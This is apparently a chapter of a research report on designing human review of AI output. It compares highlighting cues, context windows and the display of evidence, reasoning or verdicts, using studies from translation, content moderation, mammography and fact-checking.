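Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. The pool contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

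| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that people noticed | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights saved about 15 seconds per answer, but people missed many more errors. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy by about three percentage points on typical test sets, because the AI is right most of the time. The table implies a gain whenever the AI is right on more than about 75% of questions.

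Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a process whose purpose is to catch errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. With highlights, the review takes 13.1 hours instead of 17.3, and people reject 140 right answers instead of 191. But they let 45 wrong answers through instead of 28. That trade might be good for homework help, but not for drug doses.

The true differences may be smaller. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have counted as a success on a wrong answer and a failure on a right one, which matches the pattern in the table. Individual students also varied widely.

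The mistakes that fooled people show how these highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the last quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two", so checking the highlighted facts would not have revealed the error. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Matching colours can show that a number came from the question, but not that the arithmetic is right.

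### Code and translation

In an earlier experiment, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 programmers AI-written code. One version highlighted the tokens with the lowest probability, another highlighted the tokens that a trained model expected programmers to edit, and a third had no highlights. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when likely edits were highlighted, and they preferred that version. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit over plain code. The AI models are now old, but the comparison still matters because the two highlighted versions differed only in how the tokens were chosen.

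In translation, better signals have made only a limited difference. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied 42 professional editors who corrected machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Some worked without highlights, and others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or earlier edits by other professionals. Even the highlights based on human edits had only a modest advantage over the automatic ones. The subject matter, the language and the editor's own speed had more influence on whether highlights helped. Professional editors read every sentence closely anyway, so they may notice most problems without highlights.

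Marks save more time when the task is to record errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software mark likely errors before people evaluated a translation, and the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. Part of the saving is clerical, because the evaluators no longer had to mark every error themselves. They set the software to flag too many errors rather than too few, which is safer when people can easily delete a false mark, because fewer errors go unmarked.

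Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, measured how demanding this kind of work felt. Twelve annotators marked errors in eight sentences each, using a spreadsheet or a purpose-built editor with and without suggested errors. Ratings of mental demand averaged 4.1 with the spreadsheet and 4.2 with the editor alone. They fell to 2.9 when XCOMET suggested errors and 2.7 when GPT-4o did so with explanations. The suggestions seem to account for the drop in mental demand, though the editor alone reduced frustration. The researchers did not report whether the annotators found more of the errors. Lower ratings are weak evidence of a better review, because people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues found the AI explanations much easier but missed more errors.

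### Errors without a mark

Radiologists have worked with cues for longer than most other reviewers. Before the AI systems in the recent screening trials, many clinics used *computer-aided detection*, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were usually told to read the mammogram first and then look at the marks.

*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested how readers perform when the software's marks are wrong. Twenty readers saw the marks while judging 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. Another 19 readers judged the same sets without marks. The researchers deliberately included many cancers on which the software had failed. The readers with marks found fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had not marked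 correctly. This suggests that some readers took the absence of a mark as evidence that an area was healthy. The overall loss would be smaller in a clinic, where the software fails less often than it did in this test.

In practice, the older software brought little benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared clinics that adopted it with clinics that did not. After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear increase in the share of cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms from a later period. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Those who worked both ways found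 a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used the software.

The MASAI trial had a much better result with modern AI. Although it cannot show how much the marks contributed, it is a reason not to apply the older results directly to better software.

How much neglect a reviewer can afford depends on how many errors the marks cover. Let m be the share of errors with a mark, a the share of marked errors that the reviewer notices, and b the share of unmarked errors that the reviewer notices. If every case reaches the reviewer, then

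catch rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Suppose a reviewer notices 55% of errors without cues and 80% of errors that are marked. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, marks based on token probabilities cover about 35% of errors. The reviewer must then notice at least 42% of the unmarked errors to catch as many errors as without cues. The trained detector marks about 55% of errors, which lowers that minimum to 24%. A reviewer who read only the marked claims would catch 44% of errors with the trained detector and 28% with token probabilities, both below the 55% caught without cues.

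The unmarked errors may also be the hardest to notice. In the human check of the 2,000 claims, 1,709 had a disagreement score below 0.5. About 147 of these (8.6%) were wrong, out of 373 errors in total. Many were what Zhang and colleagues call *confident hallucinations*, false claims that the model repeats across its answers. SpanUQ learned from the disagreement scores, so it may also miss these errors, although the researchers suggest that a model's internal activations may contain signs of uncertainty that its answers do not.

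Zhang and colleagues warn that people may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. They recommend that designers tell reviewers that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness and avoid visual styles that suggest it does. The blue borders in the street scenes are a borderline case of such a style. People shown coloured borders edited low-uncertainty boxes less often than people shown plain ones. That was sensible with a well-calibrated detector, but it would do harm if the calibration got worse.

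### When cues help

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they suggest several conditions for useful marking. The first is that the signal has to track what needs changing. Token probabilities did not track what programmers needed to change, and they did not help people answer medical questions either. A designer can test a signal before involving any reviewers by running it on cases with known errors and counting how many of the errors it marks.

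Reviewers also need enough information to settle the marked point. Anyone can see whether a red box around a car fits, and can drag its edge into place if it doesn't. But when the name of a drug is shaded red, most people can't tell whether it is wrong, even though the shading gives them reason to worry. The cue works better in such cases with a source next to the doubtful claim.

A mark's meaning matters as much as its position. Colours that link an answer to its sources make the answer look well supported, so they are poorly suited to drawing attention to possible errors. If a design marks both sources and possible errors, the two kinds of mark should look different, and reviewers should know that a source link does not show that the reasoning is correct.

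Marks should also be few enough to stand out, yet cover most of the serious errors. These aims conflict, so the threshold for marking should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. Villavicencio and colleagues let participants adjust the threshold, which reduces clutter but also lets a hurried reviewer hide most of the marks. For high-stakes work, a designer could limit how low reviewers can set the threshold.

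Showing the marks only after reviewers have formed their own judgement can limit neglect of the unmarked parts, because reviewers first read the case without the marks. This loses much of the time saved, so it makes most sense where a missed error would be serious. Where speed matters more, the marks can appear at once, provided that reviewers still have to look at some of the unmarked parts.

An omission, such as a missing car, sentence or side effect, leaves nothing in the output to highlight, but software can sometimes mark the input instead. The editor by Wasti and colleagues highlights suspected errors in the source sentence as well as in the translation, so it can mark a phrase that the translator dropped. Similarly, software could highlight entries in a patient's record that a summary of the record does not mention.

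## Keeping enough context around a fragment

Highlighting leaves the whole case on the screen. Showing only one passage saves more reading but can remove something the verdict depends on. A reviewer may no longer know what "it" refers to, or that a footnote limits a result to adults. Reviewers may also miss faults that exist only across several passages. If two passages contradict each other, for example, reviewers who each see only one may accept both.

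Suppose an AI-written report contains two sentences: "The council opened a new crossing on Mill Road in March. Accidents on the road fell by 40% that year." A reviewer who receives only the second sentence and the accident statistics will rightly mark it as true. But together, the sentences imply that the crossing made the road safer, and according to a note in the statistics, the road was closed for repairs from April to September. The reviewer needs the first sentence to notice that the second is misleading.

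### Sentences and documents in translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem in 2018, when a team at Microsoft reported that raters judging single sentences found no significant difference in quality between its Chinese-English system and professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations both as single sentences and as whole news articles.

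| Question | Unit | Ratings, without ties | Share that preferred the human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the source better? | Sentence | 189 | 45.5% |
| | Article | 178 | 58.4% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 172 | 61.6% |
| | Article | 143 | 69.2% |

Raters significantly preferred the human translation to the machine translation for faithfulness to the source only when they saw whole articles. Their preferences on the quality of the English shifted less, and that shift could be chance. In one six-sentence article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, which nobody could notice from a single sentence. Only a handful of translators took part, and the system translated each sentence separately, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

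*Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) describes how WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has since changed its evaluation methods. In 2019 it tried giving each document a single score, but systems often tied. The organisers went back to scoring sentences with the surrounding text on view, and by 2024 raters saw ten consecutive sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that in 2025 the source texts were whole documents and professional annotators marked the translation errors. WMT (2026) also made judging quality in context a main focus of its task for automated evaluators.

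Showing the document may not be enough. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators judge English-Korean translations one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time. Some segments appeared alone, some in a document translated by one system, and some in a mixed document, where different systems had translated different segments, so names, terms and levels of formality could change within it.

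| | Segment alone | Coherent document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored no worse than the coherent ones. Yet when asked which of the matching passages read like the work of one translator, raters chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. They could notice the inconsistency, but the scoring form gave them nowhere to record it. A reviewer who answers one question per fragment also needs a way to report problems between fragments, and probably a question that prompts them to look for such problems. The mixing mainly disturbed consistency, so the experiment does not show whether raters would also fail to record a more serious fault, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

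Raters spent less time on each segment when they had the document, perhaps because they had already read the preceding text. A reviewer who receives one sentence from each of 50 documents would not save this time.

### Comments with and without the conversation

Moderators who decide whether a comment is abusive face a similar problem. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about a film's title. This example comes from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which compared labels for randomly chosen online comments with and without the previous comment. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) had made the same comparison with Wikipedia discussions.

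*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) used tweets. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) used Reddit comments that contained a hate word or replied to a comment that did. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used machine-written posts about minority groups, and a language model generated the comments before and after them.

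| Study | Items | Context added | Labels that changed | Share judged abusive, without and with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 | Previous comment and thread title | 5.2% | 4.4%, 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 | Previous comment | 5.3% | Lower with context |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 | Earlier tweets in the thread | About 12% | 18%, 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 | Previous comment | About 38% | About 25%, 28% |
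| Suvarna and colleagues | 4,302 | AI-written comments before and after | Not given | 40%, 40% |

The 12% figure comes from a later analysis of the tweets, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021). The figures for Yu and colleagues are calculated from the percentages they report. They used three labels (hateful, opposing hate and neutral), which gives a judgment more ways to change than a yes-or-no choice does.

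For a review process, the share of toxic comments missed without context is more useful than the overall share of changed labels (5%), because most comments are harmless with or without context. In the Wikipedia sample, raters with context judged 16 comments toxic, and raters without it judged nine of those acceptable. The sample is tiny, but if the verdicts with context are right, judging comments alone would have missed more than half of the toxic ones.

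The Reddit study found a similar problem in a much larger sample. Of the comments that people judged hateful when they saw the previous comment, 34.2% had looked neutral alone and 8.4% had seemed to oppose hate. When people saw comments alone, they recognised only 26.2% of those that opposed hate. Routing sends people doubtful cases, which probably resemble this sample more than a random one. Context may therefore matter more in a narrowed review than studies of random comments suggest.

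Context can move verdicts in either direction. Among the tweets, it mostly made people more lenient, since friends often swear at each other in jest. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when raters saw the thread. Menini and colleagues also found that raters with context judged 12% of tweets abusive when one earlier tweet preceded them in the thread, and 6% when more than five did. Without context, the rates for these two groups of tweets were 20% and 14%, so some of the gap comes from the tweets themselves.

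Context can change many individual verdicts without changing the overall rate. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, that rate stayed at 40%, but context made raters harsher on posts about Muslims, women and Black people and more lenient on posts about the other five groups. The balance may partly reflect the study's design, because the researchers requested one harmful and one benign context for each post.

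Some labels would have changed regardless of context, because people judge borderline comments differently on different days and two groups of raters never agree completely. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* found that context did not seem to matter in 31% of the cases it examined.

### Rewriting and splitting claims

Software can restore some missing context by rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. "It raised survival by 20%" might become "In the 2024 trial, the drug raised one-year survival by 20%", so the reviewer doesn't have to look up what "it" means. But the reviewer then judges the new sentence, which may be right where the original was wrong. If the original text claims the benefit for all patients, but the trial found it only in those over 65, adding "in patients over 65" from the trial report removes the error the reviewer was supposed to find. It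 is safer to take the added words only from the text under review and to show the original sentence alongside.

Rewriting would not help with the Mill Road report, because the sentence "Accidents on Mill Road fell by 40% last year" already makes sense on its own and is still true.

A designer must also choose how finely to split a text into claims. Smaller claims are easier to check, but there are more of them, and the reviewer may have to read the same evidence several times. Splitting can also lose the connections between claims. "The drug raised survival because it prevented strokes" contains two claims that may both be true even if the "because" is false. A condition should therefore stay with the claim it limits, and a word like "because" or "therefore" may need a separate question.

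de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, measured how much a sentence-by-sentence check can miss. They labelled 9,916 sentences and kept a separate label for those that were hateful only in combination. In one post, the writer mentioned two gay Black people holding hands, called it great, and then explained that these two would not be having children. The researchers found 168 such sentences, compared with 1,119 that were hateful alone. A check of isolated sentences would have missed about one in eight of the sentences that conveyed hate.

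### Showing more text, or letting people ask for it

Showing the neighbouring text keeps these connections, as long as people read it. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave raters all the earlier comments in a discussion, but the raters tended to ignore them completely. The researchers then showed only the previous comment and the title, and asked whether the previous comment was more, less or equally toxic compared with the one being judged. Yu and colleagues showed the previous comment first and made raters wait a few seconds before they could open the one they were judging. Both methods make people more likely to read the context, but they add time to every case.

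Many projects show a fixed amount of context. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), annotators saw the ten messages before each Instagram message. A fixed window is easy to build, but it may miss a condition that limits a claim if the condition appears 30 pages away. In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) sketch an alternative for academic peer review, in which software shows each reviewer comment beside the passage it concerns. This saves searching, but the software has to find the right passage.

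Another option is to predict which comments need context. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to do this from the comment alone. Given one comment whose label depended on context and one whose label did not, the model ranked the first as more likely to need context about 80% of the time. A moderator could then skip the previous comment in many cases, at the risk of skipping some that mattered.

People do not agree on which cases those are either. Kim asked three professional translators how much context each of 809 sentences required, and any two of them chose the same category for only 63% to 70% of the sentences. They disagreed most often about whether a sentence was enough by itself or needed the neighbouring sentences.

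Reviewers can also choose how much context to read, by opening more text when they need it. De Gibert and colleagues' labelling tool showed the whole post and let annotators open earlier posts in the thread. Annotators did so for 22.7% of the sentences they labelled hateful and 8.0% of the others, or about 10% overall. They usually wanted to understand unfamiliar slang or find out whom an insult was aimed at. Showing earlier posts only on request therefore spared annotators most of the extra reading.

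But people ask for context only when they notice that something is missing, and they have no reason to click when a hateful comment looks neutral on its own. People also differ in how much they check. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), a study of how people link parts of a text, found that some annotators looked back through earlier passages to check their interpretation, while others trusted their first reading. A button for more context works best when the default view already includes the text needed to understand the fragment.

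### A judge who sees three statements at a time

A debate between AI systems can also be too long for a person to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine one with 100 statements and a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this judge can still settle every problem that a judge of the full debate can. An amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final score, because the position on the board contains almost everything needed to check the next move. Debaters would have to supply this context in words, by repeating in each statement whatever the next step depends on.

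Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way. They ask, for example, whether someone can reliably check an inference that contains technical terms they don't understand, or whether a debater could hide a flaw in it. In ordinary arguments, a word can also change meaning between statements. A debater might use "risk" to mean the chance of death in statement 4 and the chance of any side effect in statement 60, and no window of three statements would contain both. The opponent can quote the two together, but has to notice the shift first.

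Small error rates also add up, as they do when a verdict rests on many debates. With a 1% error rate per window, a judge who checks all 98 windows has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, if the mistakes are independent. The translation and moderation experiments are only indirect evidence on this question, because nobody wrote the sentences they used to stand alone.

### Choosing the size of a fragment

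A designer can find a suitable size by testing whether verdicts change when people see more.

1. Collect fragments like those that reviewers will receive. Include many with known errors, some of which depend on other parts of the text.
2. Have different people judge the fragments alone, with the surrounding paragraph and with the whole document. Nobody should judge the same fragment twice, because they may remember it.
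3. Repeat one of these conditions with new people, to measure how much verdicts vary when the context stays the same.
4. Compare the verdicts case by case, separately for sound and faulty fragments, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average.
5. Choose the smallest size beyond which more context changes verdicts no more than the repeat did.

Invented results for 100 faulty and 100 sound fragments might look like this.

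| What people saw | Errors noticed | Sound fragments rejected | Seconds per fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment alone | 58 | 18 | 20 |
| With its paragraph | 74 | 12 | 35 |
| With its paragraph, new people | 71 | 13 | 34 |
| With the whole document | 75 | 12 | 140 |

The paragraph is the best choice. Reviewers who see it take 15 seconds longer than those who see only the fragment, and they notice 16 more errors. Reviewing with the whole document takes four times as long as with the paragraph, and the gain is smaller than the difference between the two paragraph groups. But with only 100 faulty fragments, the whole document could have a real advantage of ten percentage points, so high-stakes work needs a larger sample. The designer should also look at which errors only the document group noticed. If most are contradictions between distant sections, software could search for possible contradictions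 and show each pair of passages side by side.

An AI system can run a cheap first version of this test. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel a fifth of its dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context. One of its main findings, that the chatbots asked fewer probing questions over time, held at all four context sizes. Such a test can show which labels change with the amount of context, but people may skip text that a model would use, so the final choice of context size still needs a test with reviewers.

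If more context makes no difference, the cause may be the review form rather than the fragments, as in the experiment with mixed translations. The designer can check this by planting a few contradictions between fragments and asking reviewers whether each fragment fits the text around it. If reviewers report the contradictions only when asked, the question belongs in the form.

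## Choosing whether to show evidence, reasoning or a verdict

Besides the fragment and its context, software can show the reviewer what an AI system has found. Suppose the reviewer must decide whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. An AI fact-checker could show *evidence*, such as one quotation giving an adult's daily requirement of the vitamin (40 mg) and another giving the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg). It could add its *reasoning*, that a modest portion covers a day's needs, and its *verdict*, that the claim is accurate. Each addition leaves the reviewer less to work out but makes it easier to accept the AI's mistakes.

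### Nine forms of help

The strawberry example comes from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Its second round compared nine forms of help with an unaided baseline, using separate groups that averaged 72 people. The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the AI was right only 60% of the time, less often than the people it was meant to help.

The simplest version listed the AI's web searches and their results. The next added word-for-word quotations that the AI had selected from web pages. Others included reasoning, verdicts or a confidence score in various combinations, and one showed two reports with arguments for opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web, and the groups with AI help saw warnings that the AI's information might mislead them.

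| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart in the paper shows an unaided baseline of 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the two results beside it.

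Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but they were not significantly better than most of the other forms. With nine comparisons, there is also roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if nothing works. The results are more convincing when split by whether the AI's verdict was right. Quotations helped when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did no harm when it was wrong, while reasoning with verdicts clearly harmed accuracy when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). A likely reason is that the AI can find the right page but misread it, and a rater who sees only the quotation may still read it correctly.

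A verdict shown alone did no significant harm, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Search results without quotations made little difference. The opposing reports also made little difference, perhaps because people ignored them. Together, the two reports were twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Showing raters quotations barely changed the share of the AI's errors they caught, which rose from about 29% to 30%. Showing them reasoning and verdicts lowered it to 21%. Raters who saw the verdicts were slightly more accurate overall than unaided raters, even though they missed more of the AI's errors.

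Which form is more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right about the cases people see. At the rates in the table, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations only if the AI were right on more than about 74% of those cases. Routing sends people the harder cases, so the AI is right less often on the ones they see. A designer who tests an interface on all cases but uses it only on the doubtful ones may therefore choose the wrong interface.

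To collect enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation condition with 264 people. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority on 84.5%. When the majority votes replaced the AI's verdicts on those sentences, accuracy over the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided votes and 87.7% for the AI alone.

Every form of help made raters slower. Those with quotations completed 14.8 ratings an hour. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence, they would take about 104 hours to rate the 280 sentences and would yield 68 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. That is one extra correct verdict for every hour and a half of rating, compared with one for about every two hours with unaided votes. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the aided raters had practice that the first unaided group lacked.

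### When reviewers get better

In a third wave, Jain and colleagues recruited an average of 471 people per experiment from the same pool, many of whom had practice by then. Individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the earlier group got right with quotations. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

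| What practised raters saw | Combined accuracy of people and AI |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with a confidence score too | 88.9% |

These results suggest that practice accounts for part of the earlier rise to 91.3%. Practice may not fully explain the better unaided scores, because more capable or motivated people may have been more likely to return.

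Designers cannot permanently settle on an interface after one test with newcomers, because help that newcomers need may only slow experienced reviewers down, and a team usually contains both. Designers can keep giving every reviewer some cases without help, and remove the help if a reviewer does no better with it. The same comparison is needed when the AI model changes, because a more accurate model's verdicts are more useful.

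In the third wave, Jain and colleagues matched the form of help to the AI's confidence, but this was no more accurate than using one form throughout. The reason for matching is that verdicts do less damage where the AI is usually right. At higher confidence, the AI alone was still more accurate than people with any kind of help.

### Explanations and sources in other tasks

Chatbots usually explain their answers and sometimes link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw an AI answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered it correctly.

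| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but when the AI was wrong, they helped much less if an explanation appeared beside them. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate, so links to poor pages would probably help less.

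Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the AI's error. For example, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if the explanation was self-contradictory and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that software should search for contradictions and point them out.

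The effect of each type of help can also depend on how complex the answer is. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy on single facts, such as a study's location. When answers combined several facts, people were significantly less accurate with an AI explanation than with the full article. They trusted the explanation no more than other groups trusted the article or the retrieved paragraphs, but they trusted the AI's answers more than those groups did. A warning about the explanation alone may therefore not address their trust in the answers.

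*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) followed up the DeepMind work with a wider range of tasks, using questions on specialist knowledge, long texts, factual claims and deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% of the time when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The AI alone did about as well, at 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

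The explanations did no measurable harm, but they did little to help people correct the AI. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Over the full test set, the best combination of people and AI scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. Giving people help did not increase their contribution beyond what they had made unaided. The study was far too small to detect a difference of 0.4 points. It also had no condition with evidence alone, so it did not test the main DeepMind result.

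Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science, though each figure is based on few questions. Accuracy did not improve on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening and did not ask anyone whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a case helps only if the smaller questions include the one that decides it.

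Showing verdicts can still be the better choice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations followed some wrong ones but caught most of its mistakes, and their accuracy improved overall. On most requirements, they were more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was better than unaided reviewers here, whereas in the DeepMind study it was worse than the reviewers on the sentences they saw.

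### Making checks cheap

Researchers disagree about why people accept wrong advice and what a designer should do about it. One view is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. Their account is qualitative, but a simple version says that checking is worthwhile when

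(1 − p) × d × B > c

Here p is the probability that the AI is right, d is the chance that a check reveals an error, B is the benefit of correcting it and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose a check always finds the error and a correct answer earns 50 cents. A check is then worth up to 10 cents of effort if the AI is wrong one time in five, but only half a cent if the AI is wrong one time in 100. By this reasoning, a more accurate AI gives people less reason to check, so checks must take less effort to stay worthwhile as the AI improves.

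Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path, because following a line took much less work than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than the suggestion alone. When the software also turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.

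People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

An explanation has to make it easy to do a check that can reveal the mistake. A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone who follows the path will see the wall. A fluent explanation of a factual error may have no visible flaw, and reading it faster doesn't make the error easier to find. The highlights that linked answers to facts in the question had this weakness. They saved time, but people noticed fewer errors.

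This may be why a bonus did less in the DeepMind study. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, as they had no easy way to tell that the AI's reasoning was wrong. The different payment rules could also have contributed.

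The effort of opening a source affects how many people look at it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had one, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long per question, and may have been more careful to begin with.

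*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put two short documents one click away in the fact-checking screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no written explanation and 55% to 57% among those who saw one, so explanations partly replaced the evidence. Yet the groups accepted wrong AI verdicts at similar rates, between 32% and 39%.

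Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may have prevented the over-reliance that explanations caused in other studies. Their experiment did not test this, because every group had the evidence. Participants could also reject the AI's verdict by asking for more research, which is easier than finding the right answer themselves, as some reviewers must. The high rate at which participants opened the evidence is still useful to designers, who can easily put the relevant passage on the screen.

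### Asking for a judgement first

The opposing view is that people often skip even a reasonable check unless the process makes them think. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a requirement to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

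Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice.

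| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on them than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. That trade-off makes sense when the purpose is to catch errors. None of the three steps was significantly better than the others, so the experiment is not evidence that asking for a judgement first works better than the other two.

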